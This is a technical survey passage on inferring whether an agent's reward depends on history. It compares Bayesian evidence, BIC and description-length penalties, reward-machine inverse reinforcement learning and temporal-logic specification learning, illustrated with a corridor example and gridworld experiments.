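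The corridor shows how fast such evidence builds up. Suppose the narrow class has one unknown probability of turning to A, the wide class has two, one for each room the agent might have visited last, and each probability has a uniform prior between 0 and 1. These priors on behavior at C stand in for priors on rewards. Under the narrow class, a particular sequence with a turns to A and b turns to B has an average probability of a! b!/(a + b + 1)!. Under the wide class, the average probability is the product of two such terms, each computed from the turns that followed one of the previous rooms.

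| Record | Narrow class | Wide class | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 strictly alternating turns | 21.9 bits | 6.9 bits | 15.0 bits for memory |
| 20 turns, evenly split after each room | 21.9 bits | 22.9 bits | 1.0 bit against memory |
| 200 turns, evenly split after each room | 203.5 bits | 206.0 bits | 2.5 bits against memory |

Twenty alternating turns favor memory by a factor of about 32,000, while twenty turns with no sign of memory favor the narrow class by a factor of only 2, and 200 such turns by a factor of less than 6. The evidence against memory grows very slowly with the number of turns, whereas the corridor code's 12 bits are fixed.

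These numbers depend on the prior within each class. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) points out that Kraft's inequality applies to single distributions, so a class has no code length until someone combines its members into one distribution. A cosmology paper, *Exploring the Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy with the Jeffreys prior* (2026), notes that the penalty depends on the prior for the parameters as well as their number. A common alternative prior gives more weight to turn probabilities near 0 and 1. In the corridor, it raises the advantage of memory after 20 alternating turns from 15.0 to 17.5 bits.

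### Nested classes and the question being asked

The state-based class is nested in the history-dependent class, so fit alone never favors the state-based one. *Detecting Memory and Structure in Human Navigation Patterns Using Markov Chain Models* (2014) describes the same problem in web browsing, where models with a longer memory always fit the training data better. A measure of simplicity has to offset this advantage, and the way it does so depends on whether the observer is comparing single rewards or whole classes.

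In the corridor code, each one-node reward has a prior probability of 1/16 and each two-node description has 1/65,536, a ratio of 4,096 to 1. But there are 8 one-node rewards and 8,192 two-node descriptions, so their total prior probabilities are 1/2 and 1/8, a ratio of only 4 to 1. An observer can therefore consider each two-node machine far less probable than any state-based reward and still think the reward is fairly likely to have two nodes.

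Under any prior over single rewards, the history-dependent class is at least as probable as the state-based class, whatever the data, because it contains every state-based reward. To compare the two explanations, the observer has to separate the state-based rewards from those that actually depend on history. For example, a two-node machine with the same rewards in both nodes belongs with the state-based ones.

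The alternative is to put one prior on the classes and another on the rewards within each class, as Dalal and colleagues do. A state-based reward can then come from the narrow class or arise as a special case in the wide one. The state-based hypothesis can therefore have positive probability even when rewards vary continuously. Under a uniform prior on the two turn probabilities in the corridor, exact equality has probability zero, and no amount of data can raise it. Including the narrow class makes that probability positive, but the observer has to choose how probable the class is at the start. The 20 evenly split turns raise the narrow class's probability from 1/2 to about 2/3, but from 1/10 to only about 0.18.

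The observer also chooses the narrow class. Grünwald's example of two-symbol sequences applies directly to the corridor. Instead of a fixed probability of turning to A, the narrow class could have a fixed probability of returning to the last room visited. It would still have one parameter and lie within the wide class, but it would now contain the patrol. With a uniform prior, it needs 4.4 bits for the 20 alternating turns, fewer than the wide class. The evidence then favors the narrower class, even though its members depend on history.

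### BIC and the order of a Markov chain

The exact evidence is often hard to compute, so statisticians use an approximation called the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For a class with d free parameters and n observations, BIC in bits is

−log₂ P(D | best fit in the class) + (d/2) log₂ n.

The penalty for each parameter depends on how precisely the data determine it. With n observations, the values that fit well cover a range proportional to 1/√n. Only about that share of the prior contributes to the average likelihood, so the penalty is ½ log₂ n bits per parameter. As *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) explains, an extra parameter becomes harder to justify as n grows unless it improves the fit substantially.

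BIC omits terms that do not grow with n, and these can matter in short records. For the 20 alternating turns, BIC favors memory by 17.8 bits, compared with 15.0 for the exact evidence under uniform priors. For the 20 evenly split turns, BIC counts against memory by 2.2 bits, compared with 1.0 for the exact evidence.

Choosing how much memory to allow is an old problem in statistics. In a Markov chain of order k, the probability of the next symbol depends only on the last k symbols. If the turns at C are the symbols, a stationary policy produces a chain of order 0 and the noisy patrol produces a chain of order 1. The class of order-k chains includes all chains of lower order. Van Handel (2009), in *On the minimal penalty for Markov order estimation*, notes that choosing the order by best fit alone is not consistent, meaning it is not guaranteed to settle on the true order as the record grows.

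With m possible symbols, a Markov chain of order k has m^k(m − 1) free parameters, which is 2^k for the two rooms. Csiszár and Shields (2000), in *The consistency of the BIC Markov order estimator*, proved that BIC is consistent, meaning that for any stationary chain that can get from every state to every other, the order with the lowest BIC eventually equals the true order and stays there, with probability 1. Their proof does not need the known upper limit on the order that earlier proofs assumed.

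With such a limit, the penalty only needs to grow in proportion to log log n instead of log n. Van Handel showed that this still works if the limit itself rises slowly with n. But the constant in the proof is about a million, so the proof shows how fast the penalty has to grow without giving a usable value.

### Why the description-length estimator fails for a fair coin

Csiszár and Shields also found that the estimator BIC approximates can fail. This estimator averages over all chains of each order and adds a small penalty for the order itself. If the data come from a fair coin, whose true order is 0, the estimated order increases without limit as the sample grows. The same happens if normalized maximum likelihood, another standard description-length code, replaces the Bayesian average.

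The earlier announcement *Consistency of the BIC order estimator* (Csiszár and Shields, 1999) sketches the reason. The order-0 class does not assume that the coin is fair, so estimating the bias from the data adds about ½ log₂ n bits to the n bits for the tosses. If the order k is so high that no sequence of k tosses occurs twice, every prediction follows a sequence that has not occurred before, and the average over chains of order k gives each toss a probability of exactly 1/2. This is the correct probability, and it requires no estimation from the data.

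The only extra bits are those needed to specify k, about 2 log₂ k if the prior on orders falls as 1/k². An order proportional to log n is high enough to avoid repeats, so this number grows like 2 log₂ log n and is eventually smaller than ½ log₂ n. A rough calculation puts the crossover at around ten million tosses, so the failure hardly matters for ordinary records of behavior. BIC avoids the failure because it applies its full penalty to all 2^k parameters, including those for sequences that never recur. For high orders, this greatly overstates the number of bits the parameters actually add.

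The same estimator finds the right order for almost every choice of transition probabilities, but it fails for a Boltzmann-rational agent that values A and B equally.

A limit on the order that rises slowly with n prevents the failure. So does a fixed two-part code for individual chains, which Grünwald describes as consistent for Markov chains as long as the true chain has a finite description. Such a code can give the fair coin a short description, so it does not need ½ log₂ n bits for the coin's bias. The corridor code does this too, since a reward that is equal for A and B takes only 4 bits to describe.

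### From chains to rewards

Some of this carries over to rewards, because the reward classes are nested in the same way and a penalty that grows like log n can offset the wider class's better fit. The BIC theorem applies directly in the corridor, where the turns form a chain of order 0 or 1. However, BIC identifies the memory in the agent's behavior, and that memory may come from the planner rather than the reward.

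A node of a reward machine can also store information that no finite-order chain captures. For example, a two-node machine can record whether the agent has ever entered B, however long ago that happened. Its description is short, but a chain of any finite order would approximate it badly. The theorem also requires a chain that can return to all its states, and a machine with a permanent success or failure node violates this requirement.

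Hidden Markov models, which have hidden states, are a closer comparison but harder to handle. *About the posterior distribution in hidden Markov models with unknown number of states* (2012) reports that the improvement in fit from using two hidden states instead of one can grow without limit, even when one is correct. It also reports that the consistency of BIC was still an open question. *Consistent order estimation for nonparametric Hidden Markov Models* (2016) proves that a penalized estimator is consistent when the number of states has a known upper limit. Without that limit, multiplying the estimator's standard penalty by a constant does not guarantee consistency.

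Reward machines avoid part of this difficulty if the observer sees the events that the machine reads. The observer can then work out the current node of any proposed machine exactly, and there are only finitely many ways to connect a given number of nodes. If the observer misses or misreads events, the node becomes uncertain and the problems of hidden Markov models return.

Counting parameters is also harder for rewards. If rewards can take any value, the one-node machine for the corridor has three reward values and the two-node machine has six, but their behavior at C has only one and two free probabilities, respectively. Counting reward values would penalize the two-node machine by an extra 1.5 log₂ n bits, or 6.5 bits after 20 turns. Counting probabilities would penalize it by an extra 0.5 log₂ n bits, or 2.2 bits after 20 turns. BIC should use the smaller penalty, because changing a reward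 without changing behavior does not help the machine fit more data sets.

All these guarantees assume that one of the candidate models is correct. Grünwald warns that when none of them describes the data well, description-length and Bayesian methods can both choose badly, and in some classification problems description length keeps selecting an overly complex model however much data there is. A Boltzmann-rational planner at best approximates a real agent. If the agent tends to repeat its last turn out of habit, an extra node in a reward machine can reproduce the habit, and a longer record will strengthen the evidence for that node even if the agent's reward is state-based.

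## Choosing among reward machines with a prior on their structure

A reward machine has a structure as well as a size. Some events move it to another node, some produce a reward, and most do neither. Topper and colleagues, in their work on Bayesian IRL, put a prior on that structure and used it to infer reward machines from behavior alone. However, they fixed the number of nodes in advance, so their method does not choose between a reward with memory and one without.

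### A posterior over machines

Bayesian IRL starts with a prior P(R) over rewards and updates it on the demonstrations D, so that P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) P(R). Topper and colleagues' demonstrations record, with each state and action, the sequence λ of labels that the expert had observed beforehand. Any candidate machine can read λ and arrive at one of its nodes, which gives every recorded action an augmented state. The Boltzmann formula then applies as usual:

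P(D | R) ∝ Πᵢ [ exp(β Q(sᵢ, λᵢ, aᵢ, R)) / Σₐ exp(β Q(sᵢ, λᵢ, a, R)) ].

Two candidates may place the same history in different nodes, so the long-run values Q have to be computed afresh for each machine.

The observer knows the environment, the labels, a finite list of possible reward values and the number of nodes n. A machine then consists of two tables, one for the next node and one for the reward, each with a row for every node and a column for every label.

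The original form of Bayesian IRL, from 2007, draws many reward functions from the posterior and averages them. It is unclear how to average several machines, so Topper and colleagues look for the single best one by simulated annealing, a random search that often accepts a worse candidate at first, to avoid getting stuck, and does so less often as a parameter called the temperature falls. At each step, every table entry may change to a random value. The chance of a change starts at one half and falls with the temperature, so the search makes large changes early and small ones later. Changing only one entry at a time was not enough to escape poor machines. The search skips machines with unreachable nodes and the machine whose rewards are all zero.

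### The prior in bits

Topper and colleagues began with a uniform prior, then found it useful to favor transitions that pay nothing and stay in the same node. Each transition has a probability of 3/4 of paying zero and, independently, 3/5 of being a self-loop. The other reward values share the remaining 1/4 equally, and the other nodes share the remaining 2/5. With m labels and G reward values, a machine with i zero-reward transitions and j self-loops has the prior

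P(R) ∝ (3/4)^i · [(1/4)/(G − 1)]^(nm − i) · (3/5)^j · [(2/5)/(n − 1)]^(nm − j).

With three nodes and rewards of 0 or 1, each transition costs the following:

| Transition | Probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pays 0, stays in the same node | 0.45 | 1.15 |
| Pays 0, goes to a particular other node | 0.15 | 2.74 |
| Pays 1, stays in the same node | 0.15 | 2.74 |
| Pays 1, goes to a particular other node | 0.05 | 4.32 |

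If a robot should bring coffee to an office without stepping on a decoration, its reward machine needs three nodes, "no coffee yet", "carrying coffee" and "finished". Each node has a transition for each of four labels, coffee, office, decoration and nothing, which makes twelve transitions. Eight are self-loops that give no reward. Three more change the node but give no reward. They occur when the robot picks up the coffee, steps on a decoration before picking it up, or steps on a decoration while carrying it. The last transition, delivering the coffee, gives a reward. The machine takes 8 × 1.15 + 3 × 2.74 + 4.32 = 21.7 bits to encode.

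Under a uniform prior, each transition has six equally likely forms and so takes 2.58 bits, for a total of 31.0 bits. The structural prior therefore makes this machine about 600 times more probable than the uniform prior does. The gain comes from assuming that most events do not matter at most stages of a task.

### How much the prior counts

The value of β causes a difficulty. If it is too low, machines that fit the behavior worse than the true one can look more plausible. If it is too high, even similar machines have extremely different likelihoods, which traps the search and leaves the prior with almost no influence. Topper and colleagues set β to 50 and apply the temperature T to the likelihood but not to the prior. They pick the machine with the highest P(D | R)^(1/T) P(R), using the lowest temperature of the run. In bits, this means minimizing

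L(D | R)/T + L(R).

This is the two-part description length with the demonstrations discounted by a factor of T, the temperature. In the coffee task T ends at 300, so one bit of prior outweighs up to 300 bits of behavior, and 10,000 recorded actions count as much as 33 would at full weight. The discount keeps the prior relevant, but the selected machine is no longer the most probable one under the stated Boltzmann model. The experimenter tunes T, and so determines how much simplicity counts against fit.

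### Three gridworlds

Topper and colleagues tested the method on three small grids. In the first, the expert has to reach a charging station without touching lava, and has to dry off with a towel first if it gets wet. The second is the coffee task. The third adds a choice of coffee machines, with strong coffee worth 2 at the office and weak coffee worth 1. For each grid, they ran the search three times, kept the best reward machine, and computed an optimal policy for it. They then measured the average true reward of this policy and of the expert over 100 episodes.

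| | Recharging | Coffee | Two coffees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes, given in advance | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Demonstration episodes × steps | 1,000 × 25 | 100 × 100 | 300 × 100 |
| Machines sampled per search | 2,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Final temperature | 200 | 300 | 50 |
| Learner's average reward | 1.0 | 0.68 | 2.0 |
| Expert's average reward | 1.0 | 0.55 | 1.37 |

The learner can outperform the expert because Topper and colleagues made the expert noisy. The Boltzmann formula treats some of the expert's actions as mistakes, and the learner optimizes the inferred reward without repeating them. The advantage is clear in the third grid, where the learner always delivers the strong coffee. In the second grid, the agent sometimes slips sideways, so even a perfect policy can fail. If each episode gives a reward of 0 or 1, the gap of 0.13 in that grid is just under two standard errors.

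A high score does not guarantee the right machine. The search recovered the coffee machine exactly but made one mistake in the third grid. When a robot steps on a decoration while carrying strong coffee, the learned machine moves to the node for weak coffee instead of ending the task. An optimal robot avoids decorations under either machine, so the error does not change its behavior.

The mistake in the recharging grid bears more directly on memory. The inferred machine rewards reaching the charger even when the robot is wet. Topper and colleagues explain that the expert rarely recharged while wet, so the demonstrations contained little evidence about it. The learner still scored 1.0 because its best route avoids the water. But the need to remember contact with the water is one of the main reasons this task requires a history-dependent reward, and the search missed that dependence even with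 three nodes available. In a grid where the shortest route crossed the water, the same machine would send the robot straight to the charger while still wet.

### What fixing the number of nodes leaves out

In every test, n was the true number of nodes, so the search compared three-node machines only with each other, never with a one-node machine, which would be a state-based reward. Its success is evidence that the method can work out the structure of a memory of known size, but not that it can tell whether a memory exists.

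Fixing n also hides most of the description length that memory adds, as the corridor patrol shows. With two nodes and three labels, the patrol machine has four zero-reward self-loops at 1.15 bits each and two rewarded switches at 3.32 bits each, for a total of 11.25 bits. The shortest permitted two-node machine that predicts a coin toss at C takes 9.08 bits. One such machine gives a reward of 1 the first time the agent enters C and nothing afterwards. The patrol machine is therefore only 2.2 bits longer. With the demonstrations at full weight and a probability of 0.99 for each correct turn, it is ahead from the third turn, whereas it needed thirteen turns under the code with a variable number of nodes.

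Topper and colleagues acknowledge that learning n would be better, but the tables change size whenever n changes, so the search would have to move between spaces of different dimensions. They suggest reversible-jump sampling, a method from 1995, as a possible solution.

### How a search over sizes would run

Reversible-jump sampling extends ordinary Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves through a set of hypotheses and visits each in proportion to its posterior probability. Fan and Sisson's *Reversible Jump Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2010) describes a version in which each position is a pair (k, θₖ), where k identifies the model and θₖ contains its parameters. *Bayesian inference for continuous-time hidden Markov models* (2021) applies reversible-jump sampling to models with an unknown number of hidden states. One kind of move splits a hidden state in two or combines two into one, and the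 other updates the parameters without changing the number of states.

For reward machines, a position would be a number of nodes n and a machine R of that size. A split would copy a node and send some of the incoming transitions to the copy, and a merge would do the reverse. The sampler would accept a move from (n, R) to (n′, R′) with probability

min{1, [P(D | R′) P(R′ | n′) P(n′) q(R′ → R)] / [P(D | R) P(R | n) P(n) q(R → R′)]},

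where q is the probability of proposing each move. With continuous parameters, the ratio needs another factor for the change of dimension, but machines with a finite list of rewards do not need it. After a long run, the share of time spent at n = 1 estimates the posterior probability of a one-node machine.

The prior would need some changes before it could compare machines of different sizes. At n = 1 every transition is a self-loop, so the prior should not penalize self-loops. The observer must also choose P(n). Finally, Topper and colleagues leave their prior unnormalized. The normalizing constant cancels between machines of the same size but not across sizes, because excluding all-zero machines and unreachable nodes removes a different share of the prior at each n. In the corridor, the exclusions leave 58% of the prior at one node and 64% at two.

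With these changes, a one-node reward that predicts a coin toss takes at least 2.0 bits, and the patrol machine takes 10.6. If one and two nodes are equally probable at the start, the patrol machine becomes the more probable explanation at the ninth turn. If the temperature stayed at 300, the patrol machine would need about 2,600 correct turns to become more probable. Keeping that temperature, which only helps the search at a fixed size, would therefore favor the state-based reward over the one with memory for any record of ordinary length.

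A split that filled in both tables at random would propose the exact patrol machine only once in 4,096 attempts, so large machines would need better proposals. The observer would also have to identify sampled two-node machines with the same rewards in both nodes and count them as state-based.

For small machines, the observer can sum over every possibility instead of sampling. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) does this for environments whose observations depend on history. That problem differs from inferring rewards but involves the same comparison, here between the evidence for a multi-state automaton and for a memoryless one-state model. One environment, a maze, has memory because the first observation determines a later one. With two trajectories, the evidence still favored the memoryless model in 7 of 12 simulated data sets from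 the maze. With ten trajectories, it did so in only 1 of 48 data sets across four environments.

Murjani and Patel also tried verbal descriptions as structural priors. Of the 229 possible structures with up to three states, 179 fit the description "history matters", and 19 fit a more specific one. The first description raised the true structure's prior probability by a factor of at most 1.3, and the second by a factor of up to about 12 (3.6 bits). When a wrong description gave the true structure zero probability, no amount of data could correct the error, but mixing in a small share of the uniform prior allowed recovery. Fixing the number of states n in advance carries the same risk, because it gives zero probability to every other size.

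Murjani and Patel also prove that the odds between two models never change from their prior value if both models give the same probability to everything the agent's policy can produce. Likewise, if two reward machines produce the same policy, a search over sizes would only return the observer's prior preference between them.

### Methods that learn the size

Work on learning a memory's size from demonstrations predates reward-machine IRL. In *A Bayesian Approach to Policy Recognition and State Representation Learning*, Šošić, Zoubir and Koeppl (2016) inferred the complexity of the state representation an expert uses. They modeled the expert's policy directly, so their result doesn't show whether that complexity belongs to a reward.

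Shehab and colleagues learn the number of nodes from behavior by looking for the smallest machine that fits. In their block-stacking task, that machine merged success with failure. Neither that method nor its 2026 version has a prior over machines of the same size.

A closer relative of Topper and colleagues' method puts size and fit into one score. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, infer a finite automaton that accepts or rejects whole trajectories, without knowing its number of states. They minimize

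size(φ) + θ · surprise(φ),

where size is the length of the automaton φ in a binary code, surprise is −ln P(D | φ), and θ sets their relative weight. The code lists only transitions that leave a state, so self-loops are free, much as they are cheap in Topper and colleagues' prior.

The search looks for a trajectory whose success or failure label, if reversed, would make the demonstrations less surprising. It then samples a small automaton that agrees with the new label, and repeats. In a recharging grid like the one above, it learned from two unlabeled demonstrations that a wet robot must dry off before recharging, the rule that Topper and colleagues' search missed. One demonstration showed the robot getting wet and making a detour to dry off, so the relevant evidence was not rare. The learned automata still differed from the true one on sequences that the grid and the planning horizon made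 indistinguishable.

Even so, this score does not separate state-based from history-dependent rewards, because the number of states in an automaton that accepts or rejects whole trajectories does not measure how far a reward departs from being state-based. A one-state automaton accepts every trajectory or none, so even checking whether the robot ends at the charger takes two states, although a reward that depends only on the final location would be state-based.

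Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, use a similar trade-off when sensors misread events. Their program minimizes the length of the rules that describe a machine plus a penalty for each recorded history that the machine gets wrong. But the learning data include whether each history reached the goal, a dead end or neither, and someone who observes only behavior lacks this information. Every machine also has an initial, an accepting and a rejecting node, so a one-node machine is again not considered.

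### Structures that people supply

Another option is to have a person specify the structure and to infer only the numbers. Zhou and Li (2022), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machine*, have an engineer draw the nodes and transitions and leave some values blank. In one task, an agent has to find a key, unlock a door, drop the key and pick up an object. The engineer knows these stages but not how much reward each should give.

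The inference is hierarchical. In the first layer, a sampler proposes values for the blanks, which determine the machine's rewards. The second layer treats the rewards along a trajectory as noisy versions of the machine's output. A neural network estimates these rewards by learning to distinguish the expert's trajectories from those of an agent in training, and the sampler then adjusts the blanks to match the estimates. The prior is uniform over all values that satisfy the engineer's constraints, such as a requirement that two rewards add up to at most zero.

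Ten demonstrations were enough in all three of Zhou and Li's tasks, and even one gave good performance. Without the constraints, the method failed on the two harder tasks, but constraining only the signs of the rewards restored similar performance. The method thus relied heavily on the engineer's knowledge, which included whether the task needs memory. Zhou and Li's transitions can also depend on counts of past events, such as how often the agent has opened a door. A symbolic machine with one node can therefore be history-dependent, so the number of nodes doesn't show whether a machine uses history.

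A prior could also come from the goals people have. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, asked participants to invent single-player games in a virtual room full of toys, and translated 98 of the games into short programs. The programs use operators such as "then" and "until" to express conditions on order and duration. An interpreter modeled on reward machines runs each program on a record of play and outputs a score.

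Five of the 126 distinct structures in the games account for 47.5% of all occurrences, and half of the structures occur only once. In a code based on these frequencies, each of the five would take about 3.4 bits on average, and a structure that occurs once would take about 9. The three most common structures together describe throwing a ball into a bin, which already involves several events in order. A prior based on this code would penalize a goal more for being unusual than for depending on history, so a common history-dependent goal could have a shorter code than an unusual state-based one.

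Davidson and colleagues propose using goal programs as a prior for inferring people's goals from their behavior, but did not test this. Their model scores programs with 89 features, including size and depth, and learns the weights by contrasting real games with randomly corrupted ones. These scores are not yet probabilities. People made up the games on request in one room, so the sample may overstate how often everyday goals involve sequences of events.

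## Choosing among temporal-logic formulas with a prior on their length

An observer can also write a history-dependent reward as a temporal-logic formula. The formula describes the required events directly, without nodes, and a trajectory earns 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't. The number of symbols in a formula is an obvious measure of its simplicity, so an observer might look for the shortest formula that fits all the demonstrations. If every demonstration is a success, the shortest is a formula that every trajectory satisfies. Researchers have found several remedies, which rely mainly on something other than length.

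### Formulas with and without memory

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) uses a recharging task with a charger, lava, water and a towel, much like the one that Topper and colleagues tested. Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses such tasks with the operators G ("always"), F ("eventually"), X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then".

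| Requirement | Formula | Symbols | What the robot must remember |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never enter lava | G ¬lava | 2 | Nothing |
| Reach a charger | F charger | 2 | Nothing |
| Once wet, stay off chargers until the towel | G(water → (¬charger U towel)) | 6 | Whether it is wet |

These counts treat a negated label such as ¬lava as one symbol.

A state-based reward is enough for avoiding lava and reaching a charger. A penalty on lava cells and a reward on charger cells give the robot the right incentives in every cell, however it got there. The towel requirement needs memory, because a robot next to a charger should step onto it if dry and turn away if wet.

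Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues count two bits of history in the towel requirement, one for whether the robot is wet and one for whether it has already charged while wet. The second bit is needed only to judge whether the whole trajectory met the requirement. Judging G ¬lava also takes a bit, to record whether the robot has stepped in lava, but the robot doesn't need that bit to decide where to go.

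You can't tell from the operators alone whether a formula needs memory. In the corridor, neither F A nor F B needs memory by itself, but F A ∧ F B does, because at C the agent has to know which room it hasn't visited yet. G(a → X b), which requires b immediately after every a, needs no memory, though it sounds like a condition on history. A state-based reward can depend on the current transition, so it can penalize every step from a to anything other than b.

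### Why the shortest fitting formula is "true"

The formula "true" has one symbol and holds for every trajectory, so if all the demonstrations are successes, no formula that fits them is shorter. *Learning Temporal Logic Properties* (2022) notes that a learner with only positive examples must therefore also look for formulas that are specific to those examples. Failed demonstrations would solve the problem, since "true" wrongly accepts them, but they are often hard to get. *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (Roy, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) cites self-driving cars, where a negative example might mean hitting a pedestrian.

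Choosing the shortest formula that fits goes wrong because it counts only half of the two-part description length, the bits needed to state the formula, and ignores the bits needed to encode the demonstrations given that formula. Suppose an agent in the corridor starts in A and makes four turns at C, so there are 16 possible sequences of turns. The formula "true" allows all 16, and if they are equally likely, each demonstration takes 4 bits to encode. The formula "never enter the same room twice in a row" allows only one sequence, so each demonstration takes 0 bits. Over ten demonstrations of the patrol, this saves 40 bits, so the longer formula gives a shorter total description if it takes fewer than 40 extra bits to state.

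Ignoring length causes the opposite problem. A formula that lists the demonstrated trajectories and forbids everything else fits perfectly, but it does not predict what the agent would do on another occasion. Even a method that avoids both extremes cannot be guaranteed to identify the exact formula from positive examples alone, however many it receives. Gold proved this in 1967, as Roy and colleagues recount.

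### Comparing the demonstrator with a random agent

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues measure how surprising it would be for a random agent to satisfy a formula φ as often as the demonstrator does. Let p be the share of demonstrations that satisfy φ, and let q be the probability that an agent choosing actions uniformly at random satisfies it. They assume the demonstrator satisfies φ with probability p and is otherwise as random as possible (maximum entropy).

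Because φ only distinguishes success from failure, this assumption fixes the probability of every trajectory. Successes keep the same relative probabilities as under the random agent, but their total rises from q to p, so each one becomes p/q times as likely. Each failure becomes (1 − p)/(1 − q) times as likely. With N demonstrations, the logarithm of the likelihood, compared with the random agent, is therefore

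N · [p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))] bits.

The expression in brackets is the number of bits the formula saves per demonstration. It is also large when the demonstrator satisfies the formula much less often than a random agent would, so Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues exclude formulas with p < q.

For the patrol with four turns, starting in A, the scores are as follows:

| Formula | Random agent (q) | Demonstrator (p) | Bits saved per demonstration |
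|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Visit B at some point | 15/16 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Go to B on the first turn | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Never enter the same room twice in a row | 1/16 | 1 | 4 |
| Go to B, A, B, A | 1/16 | 1 | 4 |

The formula "True" now ranks last. The score also allows for mistakes in the demonstrations. If one patrol in ten breaks the alternation rule, the rule still saves 3.14 bits per demonstration, whereas a method that required a perfect fit would discard it.

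The last two rows tie because they allow exactly the same trajectory, although only the alternation rule would apply to a longer patrol. More generally, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove that if two formulas fit the same demonstrations and one is stricter, the stricter one scores at least as well. So if there were no limit on the candidates, no formula could outscore one that just lists the demonstrated trajectories. They avoid this by choosing from 930 formulas generated by a small grammar, all with equal prior probability. They don't penalize length, but the grammar excludes long formulas.

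In the test, the robot already had the rules to avoid lava and reach a charger. The method inferred exactly the missing rule, not to charge while wet, from five demonstrations. The search took about 95 seconds. It computed q for only 172 of the 930 formulas because the theorem about stricter formulas let it skip the rest.

For comparison, the researchers also used ordinary IRL to fit a state-based reward to the simpler task of recharging without touching lava. When they removed one charger from the grid, the path with the highest reward went through lava. This is evidence against letting the robot trade lava off against charging. It doesn't support a history-dependent reward, because G ¬lava needs no memory.

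The score wrongly changes the probabilities of whole trajectories, including events that depend on chance, as if the demonstrator could control those events. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) replaces it with a model based on causal entropy, in which the demonstrator controls only the actions. The paper also gives an encoding that reduces the computing time from exponential to polynomial in the length of an episode.

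All these methods infer rewards of 0 or 1, so they cannot represent the reward in Topper and colleagues' third grid, where strong coffee is worth twice as much as weak coffee. Topper and colleagues report that their method compares favorably with an existing one that learns only binary history-dependent rewards. Afzal and colleagues (2023) also worked on inferring LTL formulas instead of numerical rewards, in *LTL-Based Non-Markovian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

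### An explicit penalty for length

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, also compare the demonstrator with a random agent, but they count the symbols in each formula too. They base fit on violation cost, the smallest number of time steps that must be deleted from a trajectory for the rest to satisfy the formula, with later steps counting for less. A robot that enters lava once therefore has a lower violation cost than one that stays in it. A formula's fit is the demonstrator's violation cost minus the random agent's, and lower is better.

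Kasenberg and Scheutz keep every formula that no other formula beats on both fit and length. They leave the final choice to the user instead of specifying how much an extra symbol must improve the fit to justify including it. In two small environments, they ran a genetic search 20 times, with 100 formulas evolving over 50 generations. All the formulas had to begin with G.

In the first environment, an agent tries to reach a good state but succeeds only 1% of the time. The true formula is G good. When the researchers scored only the states the agent visited, 18 of the 20 runs returned G false, a formula that nothing can satisfy. G false is the same length as G good and fit the data almost equally well, because the agent almost never reached the good state. When the researchers scored the agent's choices of action instead, all 20 runs found G good.

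In the second environment, the true formula for a vacuum cleaner is G((X vacuum) U roomClean), which has five symbols. No run kept this formula, but every run kept G roomClean, with two symbols, and G F roomClean, with three. G F roomClean also fits the demonstrations slightly better than the true formula does, so a weaker penalty for length would not have helped. The three demonstrations were identical, so they provided little evidence to distinguish the formulas.

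Kasenberg and Scheutz point out that an ordinary reward function could represent both tasks, for example by giving a high reward only when the room is clean. Their experiments therefore show how a length penalty works but don't test whether it can detect a need for memory.

### Templates and a likelihood that counts clauses

In *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019) extend a method they introduced in 2018. They consider only formulas that join clauses with "and". Each clause requires a condition to hold at all times, a subtask to be completed eventually, or one subtask to come before another. The observer supplies the possible conditions and subtasks, and the method infers which clauses belong in the formula.

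This method's complexity prior mostly favors longer formulas. Each possible condition and subtask enters the formula with probability 0.8. Encoding a formula takes 0.32 bits for each one included and 2.32 bits for each one left out, so every omission makes the encoding 2 bits longer.

The prior on order is nearly neutral. One version shuffles the subtasks and then cuts the sequence into separate chains, with a probability of 0.3 of a cut after each subtask. Only subtasks in the same chain have to follow an order. With four subtasks, one particular complete order takes 6.13 bits and no order at all takes 5.21 bits. The complete order has six more clauses, one for each pair of subtasks, but takes less than 1 bit more.

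The likelihood favors restrictive formulas much more strongly. If a demonstration satisfies a formula with N clauses, its likelihood is proportional to 2^N, so each extra clause adds 1 bit per demonstration. A single demonstration in the right order therefore gives the complete order 6 bits, more than enough to offset the prior.

This rule is a rough version of the comparison with a random agent. If a random agent satisfied each clause half the time, independently of the others, q would be 2^(−N), and a perfect demonstrator would save exactly N bits. Shah and colleagues chose their rule because it requires no model of the environment, but it gives every clause the same credit. If a random agent avoids a small obstacle 99% of the time, avoiding it is worth 0.0145 bits in the comparison with a random agent and 1 bit under this rule.

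An alternative likelihood that treats all satisfied formulas alike gave too much weight to simple, uninformative formulas, a mild form of the problem with "true". The clause-counting likelihood was better at recovering the complete formula in a simulated task with four places to visit in order and five threats to avoid. In a simulated task with no required order, it ranked the true formula first when given ten or more demonstrations.

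This approach can wrongly treat habits as requirements. Six people gave 71 demonstrations of setting a dinner table, where the large plate had to come before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl. With a prior that favored longer chains, the best formula also required the fork to come before the spoon, although four demonstrations broke this rule. With the prior described above, the true formula was always among the top five.

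Another test used 24 simulated air-combat missions that an expert had labeled as successes or failures. One objective was to lose no more than 25% of friendly aircraft. The inferred formula also required the strike aircraft to release their weapons, which was not part of the objective but often happened when it was met. If the extra requirement is about the order of events, as with the fork and the spoon, this kind of error makes the reward look more history-dependent than it is.

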